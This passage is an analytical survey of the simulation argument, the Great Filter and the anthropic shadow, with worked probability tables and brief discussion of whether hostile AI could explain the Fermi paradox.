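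Bostrom also argues that a mature civilisation would have vast computing power. He estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴². To estimate the computation needed to simulate the whole mental history of humanity, he multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year and the brain's rate, and gets 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. The product is actually about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷, but the error doesn't affect his argument, because even the highest figure would take the planetary computer only about 15 millionths of a second. The simulators could also reduce the computation needed by leaving out the inside of the Earth, simulating distant stars in little detail, and filling in microscopic detail only when somebody looked.

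Let p be the share of civilisations at our level that mature and run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. For every original history there are then pN simulated ones on average. If every history contains about the same number of people, the fraction of people who are simulated is:

f = pN / (pN + 1)

Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand matures and runs simulations, but each that does runs a million. Then pN is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and f is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. The table keeps N at a million and varies p.

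| p | Simulated histories per original (pN) | Fraction of people who are simulated (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Simulated people are therefore rare only if p is much smaller than 1/N. Bostrom expects N to be enormous, so he concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach maturity.
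2. Almost no mature civilisations run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

In 2003 Bostrom did not claim to know which of the simulation argument's three propositions was true, and he thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among them. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes to him a later figure of about 20 per cent for the hypothesis that we are simulated. In 2025 he said only that it has a "substantial probability".

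The second statement requires almost every civilisation to refrain from running ancestor simulations. They might all come to think such simulations cruel, or lose interest in them, but in the example above simulated people would still be the vast majority if 999 civilisations in every 1,000 abstained. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* defends the second statement by arguing that running simulations might provoke a civilisation's own simulators, if it has any, into shutting it down. Bostrom answers on his website, *The Simulation Argument*, that this defence fails if even a tiny fraction of civilisations are willing to take the risk, or if a few individuals ignore their civilisation's interests.

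In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) pointed out that the formula can fail if civilisations that never run simulations have far more people than those that do. Suppose 99 civilisations, each with 100 billion people, mature and run 1,000 simulations apiece, while one civilisation of a billion billion people never matures. Nearly all civilisations then mature and run simulations, but only about 1 per cent of people are simulated, so all three statements are false.

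One repair is to assume that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, such as a million. A civilisation of 20 billion people would need about 100 million years to exceed that limit. The other is to compare people at the same point in history. If you rank everyone by how close their birth was to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor, each history that gets far enough contains exactly one person with rank one billion, however many people it has.

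*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* reports errors in both repaired versions and corrects them. It also argues that vague terms of size make the simulation argument look more impressive than it is. This criticism is reasonable, because "almost no civilisations" has to mean a share that is small compared with 1/N, and N is a guess about the behaviour of beings nobody has observed.

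### What the indifference principle requires

Bostrom uses what he calls a "bland indifference principle" to get from the fraction of people who are simulated to the probability that you are one of them. If you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing you know bears on which group you are in, your confidence that you are simulated should be x. He illustrates this with a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 60 per cent of people carry it and you have not taken a test, you should be 60 per cent confident that you carry it.

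Bostrom held that his principle assumes much less than the doomsday argument does. It applies only while you don't know which person you are, whereas the doomsday argument applies SSA to people who already know roughly when they were born. In the example of the 100 occupied rooms, you would give each room a 1 in 100 probability of being yours before you see the number on your door, which hardly anyone disputes. The doomsday argument also needs a rule for what that number implies about how many rooms are occupied.

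Lewis (2011), in *A note on the Simulation Argument*, likewise considers the simulation argument better than the Doomsday argument. *Why Doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* takes the opposite view and argues that people who sympathise with anthropic reasoning have particular reason to resist Bostrom's conclusion.

The choice between SSA and SIA still affects the probability of the third statement. Suppose you think it equally likely that there are no simulations and that there are 1,000 simulated histories for every original one. Under SSA, with people like us as the reference class, the probability that you are simulated is about 50 per cent. Under SIA it rises to 99.8 per cent, because there would be 1,001 times as many people if the second hypothesis were true. Anyone who uses SIA to reject the doomsday argument will therefore find it much harder to deny that they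 live in a simulation.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson rejected even the bland principle in *Are You a Sim?* (2003). He asks you to think of a distinctive evening you have had, and calls someone a "suman" if they are a human who had an evening like that or a simulated person who did not. Hardly anyone had such an evening, so if 90 per cent of people are simulated, about 90 per cent are also sumans. Applying the principle twice would make you 90 per cent confident that you are simulated and 90 per cent confident that you are a suman. You would then have to be at least 80 per cent confident that you are a simulated suman, and so did not have the evening you remember.

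In *The simulation argument*, Bostrom (2005) replied that Weatherson had misinterpreted the principle. The example does show that the principle cannot apply to every property you are unsure of having. Whether it can apply to being simulated depends on what counts as evidence. If your evidence consists only of experiences, a simulated person could have the same evidence. Weatherson suggests that your evidence may also include physical facts, such as light striking your eyes, which a simulated person would lack because they have no eyes.

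### Whether we can trust our physics

Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, found a related difficulty. Bostrom relies on scientific evidence about how powerful computers can become, but his indifference principle assumes that we have no good evidence of having real human hands. It is odd to trust the evidence about computers while doubting that our hands are real, especially since the physics we observe might be true only inside the simulation.

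Bostrom replies that his conclusion follows whether or not we are simulated. If we are not, our evidence about computers is reliable and the argument holds. If we are, he says, the third statement is true. Birch had already explained why this second claim fails. The simulators' physics might allow only a handful of simulations, whose inhabitants wrongly believe that computers can be enormously powerful. In that case, most people would not be simulated. Birch compares our position to hearing that 60 per cent of people carry the stretch of DNA when only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. It is not clear that you should then be 60 per cent confident that you carry it.

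Birch is right that Bostrom's answer leaves a gap. But someone who does trust the evidence about computers and expects many civilisations to run simulations must believe that nearly everyone with experiences like theirs is simulated. They can point to their hands as proof that they are an exception, but nearly everyone who did so would be wrong.

### Whether simulated people would be conscious

If simulated brains have no experiences, nobody lives in an ancestor simulation, no matter how many simulations are run. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) restates an objection associated with the philosopher John Searle, that a simulated mind is not a mind, just as a simulated kidney filters no blood and a simulated storm does not make the computer wet.

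*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that some simulations would not be conscious. It requires a machine's physical parts to respond to interference in the right way, so it is not enough that the machine gives the right outputs or that somebody labels its states as thoughts. If some further feature of brains matters, such as their continuous dynamics, a simulation would have to include it, but critics must identify that feature rather than just point out that the machine is running a simulation.

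That demand seems fair, because the kidney and storm examples do not settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculator does add, and nobody has resolved whether consciousness is more like wetness or addition. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) recommends assigning a degree of confidence to each objection instead of waiting for a final answer. Someone who is 40 per cent confident that simulated brains would be conscious can be at most 40 per cent confident of living in an ancestor simulation.

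### Whom to count

The formula counts only people with experiences like ours. Bostrom concentrated on ancestor simulations because he was less sure that indifference makes sense among very different observers. This restriction avoids some of the doomsday argument's problems with the reference class, but critics can still ask why it excludes other beings.

In *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, Crawford adds "Boltzmann brains", conscious brain states that random fluctuations very rarely assemble out of drifting matter. In some cosmological theories, the universe lasts so long that these outnumber both original and simulated people. Crawford concludes that something is wrong with this way of reasoning. On *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom suggests the theories are at fault and says most cosmologists now use the problem to rule them out.

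In 2019, the podcaster Joe Rogan raised a simpler objection, that we may be early and the simulations may not exist yet. Bostrom replied that it would seem early to simulated people too. If everyone guesses that they live before the first simulation, almost everyone is wrong.

### Whether anyone could test it

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for signs of alien technology, lists possible traces of a simulation, including the effects of a finite grid, rounding errors in physical laws, and shortcuts that save computing power. Bostrom thinks advanced simulators could hide their mistakes, rerun the simulation, or edit the memories of anyone who noticed, so failing to find such traces would prove little. For the same reason, he dismisses a 2025 paper in which Vazza calls it nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. He thinks Vazza wrongly assumes that the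 simulators would have to model everything.

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) makes a more ambitious argument. It holds that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can establish, and concludes that a simulation of our universe is logically impossible. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that this limits what we can know about the universe, not what a computer can produce. Ruling out a simulation would require showing that nature depends on solving problems that no ordinary computer can solve, and there is no evidence that it does. The reply is convincing, and an ancestor simulation would not need to reproduce all of physics anyway.

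Bostrom's three-way claim is easier to connect with evidence than the hypothesis that we are simulated. Discovering a danger that destroys nearly every advanced civilisation would favour the first statement, while approaching technological maturity safely would favour the other two. He also thinks that if we ran many ancestor simulations ourselves, we would have to conclude that we live in one. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) gives a new argument that we are probably simulated, but warns against assuming that discovering many simulations would make this more likely.

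### Connections with AI risk

The first statement reads as a warning of extinction. Bostrom thought its most natural interpretation was that some powerful technology destroys almost every civilisation, and he gave self-replicating nanobots, not AI, as his example. He suggested dividing confidence evenly among the three statements, which gives the first a probability of about a third. The statement does not imply that extinction is near, since humanity could remain close to its present level for a long time or collapse into primitive societies that last indefinitely.

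The simulation argument's warning about extinction applies less clearly to AI than to nuclear war. A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to run simulations, but a superintelligence that killed its makers could still simulate them, much as Moravec imagined machines replaying the human past. An AI catastrophe might therefore make simulated people more common, though the simulation argument gives no reason to think such a catastrophe is likely.

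The argument and early work on superintelligence also share the premise that minds can run on computers, and Bostrom's website lists his writings on superintelligence as background. But the argument works only if simulated people are conscious, while a machine could be dangerous without being conscious, as Leslie feared.

The third connection concerns how a superintelligence might behave if it suspected that it was simulated, which Bostrom considers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His 2024 manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* suggests that we may have moral and practical reasons to build AI that would respect the norms of any simulators or other powerful beings that exist.

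### Elon Musk's version

The argument reached a much larger audience in June 2016, when someone asked Elon Musk about it at the Code Conference in California. ACS's *Elon Musk says We're Likely Living in a Simulation* (2016) traces the question loosely to Bostrom's paper. The Washington Times (2016) reported that Musk began with *Pong*, a forty-year-old video game made up of two rectangles and a dot. Games had since become photorealistic, with millions of people playing at once. Musk reasoned that if games kept improving, they would become indistinguishable from reality, and the chance that we live in "base reality" was one in billions.

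Musk added that we should perhaps hope to be in a simulation. According to Teslarati, he said that otherwise either we will "create simulations indistinguishable from reality or civilization ceases to exist", and he thought a "multimillion-year stasis" unlikely. Griffin (2016) noted in *Elon Musk* that Musk had given large sums to research on the dangers of AI, but Musk's remarks on simulation mentioned only "some calamitous event". *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says* reports that he described the same two alternatives on Rogan's podcast in 2018.

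Musk's hope has a basis in the paper, where Bostrom writes that we may hope the third statement is true because that would make the first less probable. But Musk left out the second statement, that mature civilisations might be able to run ancestor simulations but choose not to. He also inferred simulated people from realistic games too quickly. Even a perfectly realistic game adds nobody to the simulated population if its only conscious participants are players outside it.

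His odds are also hard to reconcile with his warning. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that simulated people are rare because so few civilisations mature, then the chance that we live in base reality is at least about 1 per cent, which is ten million times one in a billion.

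## The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The first of the simulation argument's three statements is that almost no civilisations like ours reach maturity. This is hard to test on Earth, but astronomy provides some evidence. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars, many of them much older than the Sun, yet astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was.

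Robin Hanson used the Fermi paradox to make an argument about the human future. He called the very improbable step or steps between lifeless matter and a civilisation that visibly spreads through space the Great Filter, and asked where it lies. We have been lucky if most of the filter is behind us, but if most of it is ahead, we will probably fail as nearly everyone else has.

### Hanson's argument

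Hanson was defending the idea on the Extropians list in August 1996, two years before the doomsday debate, against questions from Bostrom and others. His final version, *The Great Filter* (1998), starts from life's tendency to spread. Living things have filled almost every niche on Earth, and a civilisation would need only a few members who wanted to leave home to start colonising space. Colonists would probably rearrange asteroids and capture starlight on a scale that astronomers could see. But astronomers can explain everything they see as dead physical processes, so Hanson concludes that nobody in our observable past has begun such an expansion.

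He lists nine stages on the way to one: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and a colonisation explosion. The chance that a planet goes all the way is the product of the chances of the separate steps. Suppose one star in a hundred has a suitable planet, which makes 10²⁰ planets, and call the chances of the steps p₁, p₂ and so on. Then:

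expected number of expansions = 10²⁰ × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

If planets develop independently and the expected number of expanding civilisations is 10, the chance of seeing none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005 per cent. If the expected number is 1, the chance is 37 per cent. The product of the steps' probabilities therefore cannot be much more than 1 in 10²⁰. Ten steps with a 10 per cent chance each would give a product of 1 in 10¹⁰, and ten billion civilisations would be spreading through space. With ten steps, at least one must have a chance of about 1 per cent or less, and if some steps are easy, others must be far harder.

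The same arithmetic links our past to our future.

| Chance that a suitable planet reaches our stage | Civilisations that reach our stage | Highest plausible chance of then spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 | no limit |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰ | 10 billion | about 1 in 10 billion |

Hanson (2010) points out in *Beware future filters* that even if only a tenth of the Great Filter, measured in powers of ten, lies ahead of us, our chance of spreading is below 1 per cent.

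Hanson thought his argument relied less on extra assumptions than Gott's and Leslie's. That is fair, because the lack of visible alien civilisations is an ordinary observation and the basic argument needs no reference class. It does assume that at least a few civilisations would expand and that we would notice. We need anthropic reasoning to estimate how hard the early steps were, because our own existence does not show that they were easy.

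A subscriber called Hara Ra connected the filter with AI in September 1996, suggesting that it might lie ahead and that AIs would have to be benevolent and able to contain "ruthless systems". Hanson answered that if the filter lay ahead, our chance of starting a wave of colonisation was 1 in 10²⁰. He said Extropians should then become "obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios", and referred them to Leslie's book for a list of such scenarios.

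Hanson put most of the filter in the evolution of life and intelligence. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological disaster. Even that would account for just six of the filter's 20 or so powers of ten. His essay treats machine intelligence as a likely colonist, and as a way for a civilisation to outlive the collapse of its biosphere, but not as a danger.

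### Life on Mars

In 2002 Bostrom thought we could learn little about our prospects from filter arguments, though he added that finding life that had evolved independently elsewhere would be bad news. In *Where Are They?* (2008), he developed that remark into an essay on why he hoped Mars was lifeless. He repeated the point in *The dread planet*, published in the Boston Globe on the day NASA's Phoenix probe was due to land on Mars.

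If life began separately on two planets of one solar system, it must begin easily, and the origin of life cannot be the main filter. Suppose you give a 50 per cent probability to the origin of life as the main filter, 30 per cent to some later step in evolution, and 20 per cent to a step still ahead of us. Suppose also that if life starts easily, there is a 30 per cent chance that Mars has traces of it. Bayes' rule then gives:

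| Main filter | Before exploring Mars | Independent microbes found | Mars found barren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 50% | almost 0% | 59% |
| Later evolution | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| Ahead of us | 20% | 40% | 16% |

Finding microbes on Mars would double the probability of a filter ahead, while finding Mars barren would lower it only slightly. Fossils of something like a vertebrate would be far worse news, because they would also rule out most of the later steps as the filter. Either discovery would count only if the life had arisen independently of life on Earth, since life could have travelled between the planets. Hanson had already made this point about the reported traces of microbes in a Martian meteorite.

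The LessWrong post *Late Great Filter is not bad news* questions whether evidence of a late filter is bad news, since we cannot choose where the filter is and should care only about how to respond. But it is hard to say how we should respond, because if nearly every civilisation has failed, the precautions most of them would think of have failed too, and those probably include being alarmed by the Great Filter.

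### Uncertainty in the Drake equation

Estimates of how many civilisations exist usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction with planets, the fraction of those planets where life begins, and so on, up to the average lifetime of a detectable civilisation. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the paradox arises because people use a single best guess for each factor.

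"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example in which nine unknown factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, are multiplied to estimate the number of civilisations per star. Using the average value of 0.1 for each factor gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy look practically impossible. But a few of the factors could easily be much smaller than 0.1, and each small factor shrinks the whole product. When the calculation includes the full range of each factor, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21 per cent, even though the expected number of civilisations is still 100.

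The real uncertainty is far greater. Sandberg and his colleagues let the rate at which life begins vary over more than 200 powers of ten. After accounting for our failure to detect other civilisations, they put the probability that we are alone at between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. The lower figures come from treating that failure as weak evidence, since only some of the stars have been searched, and the higher ones from treating it as strong evidence, on the assumption that civilisations tend to settle other systems.

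This greatly weakens the warning about our future. If an early filter was already quite probable, the silence mostly confirms it and adds little to the probability of a late one. The result depends on how wide a range of probabilities one allows for the origin of life, but a wide range seems right while nobody has seen life begin. Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently would rule out most of that range. The 2026 conference paper *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* still treats the filter's position as an open question, on which both humanity's long-term fate and the best strategy for finding life depend.

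### Whether AI could be the filter

Bostrom pointed out in 2008 that a danger can be serious for humanity without being a plausible filter. An asteroid might kill us, but some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape asteroids, and one of them could fill the galaxy. A thousand-year collapse is not a plausible filter either, because many planets have had billions of years to recover from one. The best candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that destroys almost all of them.

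AI seems a plausible candidate for the Great Filter, because any civilisation that could travel between stars would probably have built computers first and would have the same reasons as we do to make them more capable. A machine cleverer than its makers might also defeat whatever precautions they took, which would explain why so few civilisations survived. Bostrom listed superintelligence with destructive goals among the possible causes. *Answering Fermi's Paradox* (2001), an essay on Kurzweil's website, had already proposed an answer based on "artilects", or artificial intellects.

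In his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, written before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman gave one of his four favourite explanations of the Fermi paradox: biological intelligence always creates machine intelligence, which destroys its creators and then "for some reason" makes itself undetectable. The post was explaining why humanity might not survive superhuman machines, and its main argument resembled Bostrom's from 2002, that a machine might destroy us for resources it could use to reach some other goal.

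The main difficulty lies in Altman's "for some reason". A machine that destroyed its makers to get resources would have the same motive to spread to other planets and stars, and others would see it. Gregory Lewis, in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, concludes that hostile AI destroying civilisations like ours cannot be the main part of the filter. Katja Grace, quoted in *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox*, similarly argued that if anyone else had been able to create such a machine, our part of the universe would already show signs of it. Bostrom's essay has the same difficulty, because he lists superintelligence as a possible filter but also expects self-copying probes controlled by AI to be the most likely colonists. He calculated that at a tenth of the speed of light they could settle the galaxy in a couple of million years.

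People who worried about AI did not generally rely on the Great Filter. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What if post-singularity civilizations expand at the speed of light?* wrote that it had always been a standard belief around the Singularity Institute that hostile AI makes the Fermi paradox worse.

The objection does not show that AI is safe. If the filter is the origin of life, almost no civilizations have ever built AI, so the sky would look equally empty whether AI usually kills its makers or serves them well.

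One reply is that the machines might stay at home. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) doubted that a superintelligence would share our urge to explore, and thought that only one of our three main motives (resources, freedom and curiosity) would be imperative for it, namely resources. But that motive is enough to make a machine expand, and the reply has to hold for almost every machine that anyone has ever built. Altman's suggestion that the machines hide would also have to hold for almost all of them.

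A better reply is that AI could destroy a civilisation without being able to replace it. A system that helped someone start a nuclear war or release a plague might stop working soon after the people who maintained it died. Like other disasters, this would leave nothing for us to detect, but to explain the silence it would have to happen to almost every civilisation before it built machines that could maintain themselves.

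The radio astronomer Michael Garrett argued in 2024 that AI could be the filter because it limits how long technological civilisations last (introduced in Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?*, 2024). He suggested that they typically last less than 200 years, and that superintelligence arrives before they can establish themselves on several planets. If a new civilisation started transmitting somewhere in the galaxy every ten years and each lasted 200, only about 20 would be transmitting at any time, and our telescopes could easily have missed them. This explains the lack of radio signals, but it explains the absence of colonising machines only if the AI also perishes or stays hidden in nearly every case.

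### Expansion too fast to see

The LessWrong discussion about expansion at the speed of light also suggested that we might see no expanding civilisations because the first visible sign of one arrives only just before its colonists. If a civilisation started a billion light years away and spread at 99 per cent of the speed of light, its light would reach us only about 10 million years before its colonists, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At half the speed of light, we would have a billion years' warning. Another observation selection effect applies here, because new observers like us cannot evolve in a region once colonists have taken it over. Everyone who sees an empty sky therefore lives somewhere colonists have not yet reached.

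Hanson and three colleagues built a model on this idea in 2021, with what he calls "grabby" aliens. They started from a different puzzle, that humanity seems to have appeared very early. If evolution must pass several very improbable steps, most civilisations should arise on long-lived planets far in the future. Hanson's explanation is that expanding civilisations will have taken those planets by then. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Robin Hanson*, he describes a universe that starts out empty, in which some civilisations expand for a few billion years and then meet one another. The model gives these estimates:

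| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of the universe that expanding civilisations already control | 40 to 50% |
| Time until we could meet one | 200 million to 2 billion years |
| Galaxies that each will eventually control | 100,000 to 30 million |

The figures rest partly on the anthropic assumption that our date of origin is typical of the dates when expanding civilisations begin. Scott Aaronson discusses the model in his blog post *Once we can see them, it's too late*.

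Hanson and his colleagues also considered civilisations that do not expand. They calculated that for even one other to have existed in our galaxy, the chance of such a civilisation later expanding must be no higher than about 1 in 10,000. Evidence of past neighbours would therefore still be a bad sign for our own future.

Fast expansion weakens the case against hostile AI being a common fate of civilisations, because fast-expanding machines could be widespread without our having seen them. But it does not make AI the filter, because a machine that kills its makers and spreads across a million galaxies has completed Hanson's nine stages. The model does not distinguish it from a civilisation that its founders would approve of.

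### Grace's argument from SIA

Katja Grace found that SIA, the usual reply to the doomsday argument, leads to a doomsday argument of its own when combined with the Great Filter. She published the argument as *SIA doomsday* in March 2010 and developed it in her honours thesis later that year.

We can infer the rough size of the whole filter from the silence, so if less of it is behind us, more must be ahead. A smaller filter behind us also means that more planets reach our stage, and SIA favours hypotheses with more observers in our position. It therefore favours a small filter in the past and a large one in the future.

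Two hypotheses could each explain why only one of a million planets produces a civilisation that spreads. On the first, only one planet reaches our stage. On the second, all of them do, and then all but one fail.

| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 99% | 1% |
| Civilisations that reach our stage | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Civilisations that go on to spread | 1 | 1 |
| Probability under SIA | about 0.01% | about 99.99% |

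Our chance of spreading falls from 99 per cent to about 1 in 10,000.

*SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains why SIA avoids the original doomsday argument but not Grace's version. In the original, SIA favours hypotheses with more people, but most of the extra people live later than we do, so learning our birth rank cancels this preference. In Grace's version, the extra people are at our own stage on other planets, so the preference remains after we learn our stage.

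Grace's *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters* explains that the other rules mostly lead to the same conclusion. Neal's method, which uses all of a reasoner's evidence, gives similar results to SIA. SSA's result depends on the reference class, but if the class includes both us and the people who would live after a future filter, it is essentially the doomsday argument. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, concludes that anyone confident that one of these rules is right should think human extinction more likely than they otherwise would. Choosing SIA over SSA therefore does not by itself justify optimism.

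The LessWrong post *SIA won't doom you* objects that the argument ignores timing. If most civilisations reached our stage at about the same time, none would have had time to spread, and we could infer nothing about their fate from the silence. The objection is right in principle, but many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so it works only if something delayed life almost everywhere.

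*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises a more serious problem. Suppose that in the example, the one civilisation that spreads runs a billion simulations of civilisations at our stage. The total at our stage is then about 1,000,000,001 with an early filter and 1,001,000,000 with a late one. Because these totals differ by only 0.1 per cent, SIA leaves the probability of a late filter at about 1 per cent, and implies that we are almost certainly simulated rather than almost certainly doomed. A commenter on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* likewise reported that SIA does not imply doom once the model includes simulations of people like us. Grace's original result still applies to anyone who is sure they are not simulated.

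Even if Grace is right, her argument offers little support for the usual fear of AI. In the example with a late filter, only one civilisation in a million leaves behind anything that spreads, whether its own descendants or the machines that killed them, so a superintelligence that destroys humanity and then colonises space is as improbable as a flourishing human future. The argument instead raises the risk of disasters that leave nothing visible, such as engineered diseases or an AI that fails along with its makers. One commenter on Grace's summary concluded that SIA should make people less concerned about AI relative to other existential risks.

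## What past survival and evolution can tell observers

Any observers who study their own past will find that their ancestors survived every catastrophe and that evolution on their planet produced intelligence. Many people take our long survival as a sign that humanity is hard to kill. Some philosophers and roboticists have taken the evolution of the human brain as a sign that engineers can build intelligent machines. Both inferences may be weaker than they look, because we would find survival and intelligence in our past however unlikely they were.

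### The anthropic shadow

Bostrom warned in 2002 that our survival so far does not prove we are safe. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom tried to work out how large an error we could make by assuming it does. Scientists estimate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars partly by counting traces of past events. But the worst events would have left nobody to count them, so the record has a gap, which the paper named the anthropic shadow.

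Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe. It happens with probability P, and if it does, the line of life that leads to observers survives with probability Q. Of the observers who exist later, the share who find a catastrophe in their past is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe, P, is 0.5, the probability that life survives it, Q, is 0.1, and there are 1,000 planets like ours. The catastrophe misses 500 planets and strikes the other 500, where life survives on only 50. Observers therefore exist on 550 planets, and those on 50 of them, about 9 per cent, find a catastrophe in their past. The true probability, 50 per cent, is 5.5 times as high. The table shows this factor for other values of P and Q.

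| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | Factor if P is 50% | Factor if P is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 99 |

The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust an estimate based on past frequency for an event that would certainly wipe out humanity. For instance, if a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit Earth in the past million years, we would not be here to find the crater. The absence of such a crater therefore does not show that such impacts are improbable.

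The correction matters only for hazards that could have wiped out our ancestors and that we know mainly from evidence on Earth. Astronomers can find asteroids directly with telescopes and can learn how often stars explode by observing distant galaxies. Supervolcanoes are the best example of a hazard without such outside evidence. The eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people.

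### A limit on cosmic catastrophes

The bias is most severe for vacuum decay, the change in empty space that Leslie feared a particle accelerator might set off. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that accelerators were safe because higher-energy cosmic rays have struck Earth and the Moon for 4.5 billion years without triggering it. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed any other outcome.

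Tegmark and Bostrom had found a way around this problem in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). If vacuum decay often destroyed whole regions of space, few regions would survive long enough for late-forming planets to produce observers, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date, t, by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region survives until then if catastrophes strike once every τ years on average. They then asked how small τ could be before it became too improbable for an observer's planet to have formed as late as Earth.

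| Confidence level | Shortest average time between catastrophes |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years |

They summarised the last row as a limit of one catastrophe per billion years, or about a one in ten million risk per century. They also concluded that such a catastrophe is highly unlikely in the next billion years, but the limit does not support that. If catastrophes came once every 1.1 billion years on average, the chance of at least one in the next billion would be about 60 per cent.

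The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found a mistake in the first version of the argument. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he points out that an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. Early and late planets therefore have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so Earth's formation date cannot be used to estimate the rate of impacts. In their extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and use the date only for vacuum decay, which would also stop new planets from forming. For black holes and other dangers that consume planets one at a time, they rely on the survival of the other planets in our solar system.

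Tegmark and Bostrom also put the risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion per year, assuming that nature produces equally dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. Kent replied that, on cautious assumptions, nature might produce them only ten times as often, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion per year. He also argued that even a one-in-a-trillion risk is not obviously acceptable when the loss would include all future generations.

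### The case against the shadow

The Oxford philosopher Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is necessary. Ćirković and colleagues calculated what survivors will probably find if the true probability is 50 per cent. But people who have already examined the record need to know which probability it supports, and their evidence includes their own survival.

Suppose the geological record covers 11 periods and shows one supervolcanic eruption, and we know that each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of ending all life. The raw frequency is 1 in 11. Multiplying it by 5.5, which seems necessary to correct for the anthropic shadow, gives 1 in 2. The table compares how well each figure accounts for the evidence.

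| | If the true chance per period is 1/11 | If it is 1/2 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1/11, by a factor of 280 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 9.9% | 39% | 1/2, by a factor of 3.9 |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1/11, by a factor of 72 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow, which favours a higher chance of eruptions. Survival favours a lower chance much more strongly, and the combined evidence supports the raw frequency. Once we know there was exactly one eruption, the chance that life survived it is 10 per cent however common eruptions are, so survival gives no further reason to adjust the estimate. Thomas compares ignoring the first row to interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

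Thomas argues that the evidence you have matters whether or not you could have had different evidence. This answers a defender of the shadow who says that survival should not count because nobody could have observed the alternative. Thomas compares the situation to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Normally, you learn nothing about the pond from finding no small fish in the net. But if you know that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though you could not have caught one.

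Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. She can obviously treat life's survival on Earth as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, can know everything she knows about both planets. The main difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of how common deadly eruptions are.

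SIA gives the same answer for a different reason. If there are very many planets like Earth, then after 11 periods 280 times as many will still have observers with an eruption chance of 1/11 as with a chance of 1/2. SIA favors the lower chance by that factor, so survival counts fully as evidence. Under SSA, with only present-day observers in the reference class, some planet will have survivors on either hypothesis, so survival doesn't favor either one and the anthropic shadow returns. If Earth were the only such planet, survival would count even under SSA, because a more dangerous universe would probably have no observers by now.

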